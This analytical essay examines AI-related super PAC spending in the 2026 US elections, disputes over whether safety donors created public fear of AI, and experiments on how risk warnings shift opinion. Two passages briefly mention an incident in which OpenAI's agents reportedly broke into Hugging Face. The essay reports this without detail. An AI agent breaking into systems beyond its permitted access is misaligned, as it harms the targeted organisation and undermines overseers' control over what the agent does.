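Gage's total for the whole industry side is lower than Hashim and Irwin's figure for Leading the Future alone three weeks earlier, although the network kept spending, so the counts are too imprecise to add or subtract. The broad picture is the same in each. By election day, the committees that favoured regulation had spent considerably more on candidates than those that opposed it. The opposite had been true in Texas in mid-March, when Leading the Future's Republican arm accounted for more than three quarters of AI spending on congressional races.

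These federal filings leave out some of the industry's money. Meta has funded super PACs aimed at AI policy in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which makes the final recipients harder to identify. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, adds that a watchdog group accuses the network of breaking disclosure rules.

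Some donors gave because they worried about the other side's spending. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in effective altruism in New York, told Curi that he did not want politicians to feel they "can't say anything" for fear of a rich opponent. He had watched the cryptocurrency industry influence candidates' positions in 2024. He gave to candidates in both parties who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously.

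### What voters heard about AI

Nobody seems to have published a count of the advertisements by topic, so the best evidence is each side's public arguments. Pro-industry donors said they wanted to stop the United States from losing to China. Safety groups described AI as a threat to jobs, children and the environment, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Neither side's arguments included the danger of losing control of advanced AI, which led many of the safety donors to give.

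It makes sense for a campaign to appeal to worries that people already have, as the Future of Life Institute's advertisements did, and data centres were an obvious choice in 2026. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and in South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Someone who followed that race closely could have learnt a lot about electricity and land use without hearing why researchers might fear more capable AI models.

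Campaign money is a poor way to educate the public about extreme risks. Public First spent about $15 million supporting one candidate in New York, enough to make about 86 films at the cost of AI in Context's second film. The film-makers could have spent half an hour explaining an experiment and the objections to it. The purpose of the $15 million, however, was to elect an ally who could vote in Congress.

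Candidates can be more direct than the committees that support them. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, which he described as "the existential crisis of our time". He beat his Republican opponent, so the message evidently didn't prevent him from winning, but one race in a good year for Democrats can't show that it helped.

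PauseAI UK has tried to get the benefits of both approaches. It talks about lost jobs and autonomous weapons as a "stepping stone" to extinction, because more people find them easy to imagine. It also sees its name as a way to avoid watering down its message, since anyone who joins knows that the group wants a pause. The name of Jobs and Democracy, one of Public First's committees, offers no such protection because it doesn't state a policy.

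### The Bores primary

The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York in June. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on large AI developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge puts their combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which would be 42 per cent of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

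Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future therefore defeated the candidate it opposed but did not get a congressman who shared its views. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, and its candidate finished second. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI, which may have mattered more to Public First than the result.

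Leading the Future was much more cautious after that. Only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to Sledge. Observers told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

### Did the spending change the results?

In November, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general election races that Gage lists. Its largest expenditure was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican who lost to Andrews. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Their lists have eleven entries in total because Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, is on both.

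Nine of those ten were Republicans, and Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night. Gage rightly warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing between the parties. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. The national swing cannot explain his defeat, which makes it the group's most interesting result, but many other things could have decided a single race.

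Public First is a better test because it backed candidates from both parties with the same aim. Gage names four Democrats, all of whom won, and five Republicans, four of whom lost. If the network's support had decided these races, its Republicans should have done about as well as its Democrats. A candidate's party seems to have mattered far more than the network's support.

Win rates can also mislead when committees choose safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for Leading the Future. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Supporting a favourite may earn the winner's gratitude, but the win doesn't show that the money persuaded voters.

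Ohio's 2024 and 2026 Senate races show how easily a committee can take credit for a result. When Sherrod Brown lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake said it had removed him. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, but he beat Husted. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together could claim credit for his win with no better evidence than Fairshake had in 2024.

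Experiments also give reason to doubt that advertising decides many general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of campaign contact's effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most of the experiments tested personal contact or mail, so they are weaker evidence about television. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed people real advertisements from the 2016 presidential race and found an average effect on voting intentions of about 0.7 percentage points, which matters only in a very close race.

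Campaign spending may have a larger effect in the kinds of races that AI donors chose. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising had much larger effects in elections for lower offices than for president, probably because voters know less about the candidates. Primary voters also cannot rely on party labels. The $21.3 million spent on Bores may therefore have moved more votes than it would have in November, but the two networks were spending on opposite sides.

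A super PAC can also influence politicians who never face its advertisements. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, which requires only that lawmakers believe the advertising works. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election and says it is preparing for 2028. But in its last weeks of campaigning it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Helping to re-elect a co-sponsor is unlikely to frighten other lawmakers away from such a bill.

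## Did donors create public fear of AI?

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic and blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups that warn about the technology. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of these groups. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, and concludes that the movement is top-down.

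The same few donors help pay for researchers who warn about AI, reporters who interview those researchers, and advisers who explain the subject to politicians. Someone who hears a warning from a professor, a newspaper and a senator may assume that all three reached it independently. If the same donors supported the professor, the reporter and the senator's adviser, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

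Sacks has his own interests in this dispute. He comes from a venture capital firm and has long argued against regulating AI, and by April 2026 he had left the White House and started an AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. These interests are a good reason to check his evidence, but they don't mean he is wrong.

### What the billion dollars includes

A post by Weiss-Blatt, copied in the online bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, explains one way to reach a figure of $1 billion for spending on existential risk from AI. Two summaries of public data had put the spending at $500 million and $883 million. Weiss-Blatt added $665 million for the Future of Life Institute to each, which brought the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

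The $665 million is almost certainly Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency, valued before the losses that cut it to roughly $400 million. Using the smaller figure would reduce the lower total to about $900 million. Part of what remained serves as an endowment, so the institute lost or saved a large share of the billion rather than spending it on persuading anyone.

Much of the donors' money, including a large part of Coefficient's, went to research. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Roytburg that the organization supports nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and that AI could also speed up science and economic growth.

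Nobody seems to have published a total for public communication alone. Three of the larger known amounts are Tarbell's recorded funding ($26.0 million), the Future of Life Institute's marketing and communications in 2025 ($5.8 million), and the costs Abramovitch counted for four YouTube channels ($5.7 million). Together they total about $37.5 million, or less than 4 per cent of $1 billion. This sum leaves out many other projects, but it also includes money for reporters whose editors control what they publish. Even if the true figure were five times as high, more than four fifths of the billion would have gone to other work.

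In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt published a larger map totaling $2.879 billion. It matters which years and what kinds of money that total covers. Much of Manifund's total for 2026, for example, consisted of plans and estimates. Money that donors were still planning to give in late 2026 can't explain why Americans distrusted AI in 2025.

### Following the money on both sides

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, or legal demands for evidence, to nonprofits that had criticised it, seeking records of their funding. Tani calls these demands legal threats. The NBC News story that led to the dispute over Tarbell was about these subpoenas.

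It is reasonable to ask who pays a critic, and part of the answer is already in grantmakers' public records. But lawyers are expensive. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups OpenAI targeted, has an endowment, whereas a group with a budget of a few hundred thousand dollars might decide that criticising OpenAI is not worth the legal bill, even if it has nothing to hide.

By September 2026 the accusation also covered the people who test AI systems. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a cycle in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations interpret alarming incidents, donors subsidise the journalists who report them, and the resulting fear leads to calls for giving the evaluators more power. Some of these connections are real, since investors in AI companies do help fund groups that scrutinise those companies.

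However, much of the article's evidence has little to do with public fear. One of its main examples is an adviser to an OpenAI programme who had once proposed restricting Donald Trump's Facebook account. The cycle also depends on alarming incidents, and donors did not invent the most famous one, in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

Industry insiders and their political allies have meanwhile run a campaign of their own, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston's (2026) analysis for Model Republic. The campaign came after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, announced his resignation on 8 September in a series of posts on X. The posts had 173 million views by the time Johnston wrote about them later that month. Attacks on people who warn about AI rose sharply immediately after the announcement.

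Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups such as Leading the Future. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

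The analysis is good evidence that well-connected people promoted these arguments, but weaker evidence of coordination. Johnston searched for posts that attacked AI safety, so his sample cannot show how common such attacks were overall. Many accounts posting at once could have been following a plan or reacting to the same news. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, and by some people on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

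Model Republic also takes a side in this dispute, but Johnston accepts that well-funded groups are working hard to publicise AI risk and that they deserve scepticism. He argues that the accusation applies equally to the people making it. If he is right, an argument's funding is a reason to check it, whichever side it came from, but readers still have to judge the argument itself.

### Did public concern follow the money?

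Sacks's main evidence was an international poll. In China, 83 per cent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

AI safety donors presumably spend much less in China than in the United States. But the two countries also differ in press freedom, recent economic growth, and what their governments tell people about AI. Any of these could explain part of the gap in public worry about AI, and a poll taken at one time can't show whether Americans became more worried as the grants increased. A fairer comparison would use other rich democracies where these donors spend little. If people there were just as worried, American grants probably wouldn't be the main cause, although American news stories and videos also reach other countries.

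Donor spending and public attention have not risen at the same pace. Coefficient's commitments to AI safety, security and field-building doubled between 2024 and 2025 and were on course to nearly triple in 2026. But the importance the public placed on AI rose more in one week of September 2026 than it had over the previous year, according to Blue Rose Research polling cited by Johnston. The increase followed Coxon's resignation.

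Donors may have helped that story spread, because they had funded groups and reporters who were ready to explain it. But it began with an employee leaving an AI company, not with an advertisement. The poll also measured how important people found the subject, so some of the increase could have come from people who were interested in AI but not afraid of it.

The argument that AI could be dangerous is also older than most of the donors' money. Yudkowsky turned to the subject in 2005, ten years before Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grants. Alexander (2026) makes a similar point in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which disputes the claim that AI companies invented the fear to promote their products. He writes that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed.

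Alexander, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, adds that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey is strong evidence against a company plot but weaker evidence against donor influence, because donors have spent years funding courses, conferences and academic posts.

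Hashim and Irwin found that by October 2026, Leading the Future, a network on the industry's side, faced an electorate that wanted AI regulation despite the network's large funding. This is not a direct test, because the network was trying to win elections rather than change people's opinions of AI. Still, if large sums could easily determine how Americans felt about AI, the industry should have been able to make them feel better about it.

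### What people are afraid of

The public's fears mostly differ from the donors' own, which suggests that donors did not create them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In the largest, 4,800 Americans rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harms, and less likely to cause it. The immediate harms that worried people most included bias, misinformation and job losses. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg much the same answer to Sacks's claim.

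Warning people about extinction is also a poor way to get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. In a randomised British trial in 2026, 3,467 adults read about different AI harms, and extinction scored lowest for willingness to act, at 14 out of 100.

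Weiss-Blatt has reported similar results. According to Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory entry for Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, one issue argued that doomsday warnings had neither concerned nor mobilised the public, and that years of talk about extinction had "failed to resonate". Sacks used Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that donors had frightened the country, but warnings that left most people unmoved can't have created much fear, even if donors paid for them.

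This evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that donors who fear extinction have made people more afraid of losing their jobs or of what chatbots do to children, because campaigners have learnt that these subjects work better. In July and August, the consultancy Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal men and women. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the story that worked with all four groups began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then to future catastrophes.

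A message built this way depends on worries people already have, so donors here seem to be following public opinion at least as much as leading it. Coefficient, the largest donor, also excluded many present-day harms from its call for AI policy projects. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements about work and families fit this version of the charge better, but that campaign began in February 2026, three months after Sacks complained about public distrust.

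### How much a warning changes people's minds

Experiments can show whether warnings about catastrophe can raise concern at all. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

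People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing existential harm. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another, or 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the change was too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

A whole evening on the subject had a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event also included a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Attendees' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if nobody impeded its development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Afterwards, 96 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

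People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less than newcomers did. But the survey had no comparison group, and the audience was very unlike the general public: at least half put the risk at 50 per cent or more before the talk. The discussion also covered more than one point of view, so any listeners who became more worried may have learnt something, which is hard to describe as manufactured fear.

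News articles and videos had effects between these two. A campaign group ran ten surveys of 50 people each, in which participants read or watched something about AI's dangers. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos increased awareness more than articles did, but each survey was too small for the group to compare individual articles or videos very precisely.

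The content of a warning seems to matter more than its vocabulary. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared texts that described AI in more or less human terms and found that the wording had a negligible immediate effect. Participants who read explicitly about risks changed their views within a single session. In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about identifiable victims increased it more than statistics did.

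Most of these studies measured people's reactions immediately, so they provide little evidence of how long the effects last. The ten surveys did not measure this either, but the paper reporting them cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect persists. If so, a donor who wanted to keep a whole country worried would have to reach most of its people repeatedly. AI in Context's most popular film has 10 million views. Even if each view came from a different American adult, the film would have reached less than 4 per cent of the country's adults.

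Judging by these experiments, donors could have created some public fear of AI, but probably not as much as Sacks described. Warnings can make people more worried about extinction, at least briefly. But donors have paid for far too little exposure to explain why most of the country distrusts AI, and most people don't say extinction is what worries them.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

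Some critics think donors did harm by drawing attention away from other problems. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, blames technology executives, who she says are growing very rich while people argue about an AI apocalypse and ignore data centres and military uses of AI. Others make the same complaint about safety groups and their funders. The complaint assumes that people have a limited amount of concern, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about bias or jobs.

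Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, after a correction for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Researchers usually look for a figure below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
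|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 (3,000 people) | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 (4,800 people) | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Their impact if they happened | 2 (3,000 people) | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happened | 3 (4,800 people) | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | 2 (3,000 people) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
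| Their likelihood within ten years | 3 (4,800 people) | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one row of the table gives any support to the complaint. In experiment 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. This effect did not appear in the larger third experiment. The clearest result is that concern about present harms increased. Reading about one danger from AI may make people more suspicious of AI in general.

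*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It splits the complaint into separate claims, including one that such talk leads politicians to concentrate on future AI, and finds them largely unsupported. It concludes that attention to immediate concerns did not fall as talk of extinction spread, and in some cases grew. The analysis appeared in January 2025, before the largest increases in AI safety funding, so it doesn't show what has happened since.

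### Journalists, officials and the terms of the debate

Changing the minds of a few people in important positions costs far less than changing the public's. The first class of Horizon fellows cost Open Philanthropy almost $3 million, about a fifth of what Public First spent on one New York candidate. One adviser may brief a senator every week, and one reporter may spend years choosing which experts a newspaper quotes on AI.

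The distraction complaint is also harder to dismiss for institutions than for individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that individuals are distracted. But an institution has a limited budget and staff, even if its members can worry about many things. A regulator that hires five experts on losing control of AI may have no money left to hire one on discrimination. The review treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise as an open question, and cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

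A staff member at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, also thinks quiet work achieves more than publicity. Writing as lukeprog, he argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. His examples included export controls on chips, AI companies' safety policies, a network of government safety institutes, and the draft code of practice for the European Union's AI law. He said earlier writing about AI risk had influenced many of these people.

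He presents this as a success, but a critic could use it as evidence for the charge. If he is right, donors influenced policy mainly by supporting a small number of specialists, and public fear mattered less. That influence also deserves scrutiny, because voters are less likely to notice it than an advertisement, but Sacks accused donors of something different.

Donors can also influence the words people use to discuss AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and company executives signed it. Hoes and Gilardi cite it as a prominent expression of the case for existential risk, and the Harvard survey asked a question in very similar words. The statement cost almost nothing to write, and it gave journalists, politicians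 and pollsters a standard way to ask about AI.

Researchers could look for this kind of influence by tracing where such phrases first appear. If a phrase appears in a funded group's publications, then in articles by reporters who share its donors, and only later in hearings and bills, the donors probably helped spread it. If officials were already using the phrase, the donors more likely adopted it from them. Researchers would need to run the same test on phrases from the industry's side, such as "doomer", which Sacks and others have used against people who warn about AI.

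The people attacking the donors have also had some influence. In September 2026, around the time of the backlash that Johnston studied, Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Tani reports that critical articles, especially in Politico, bothered Open Philanthropy, and that it hired more people with political communications experience in the months when it changed its name to Coefficient Giving.
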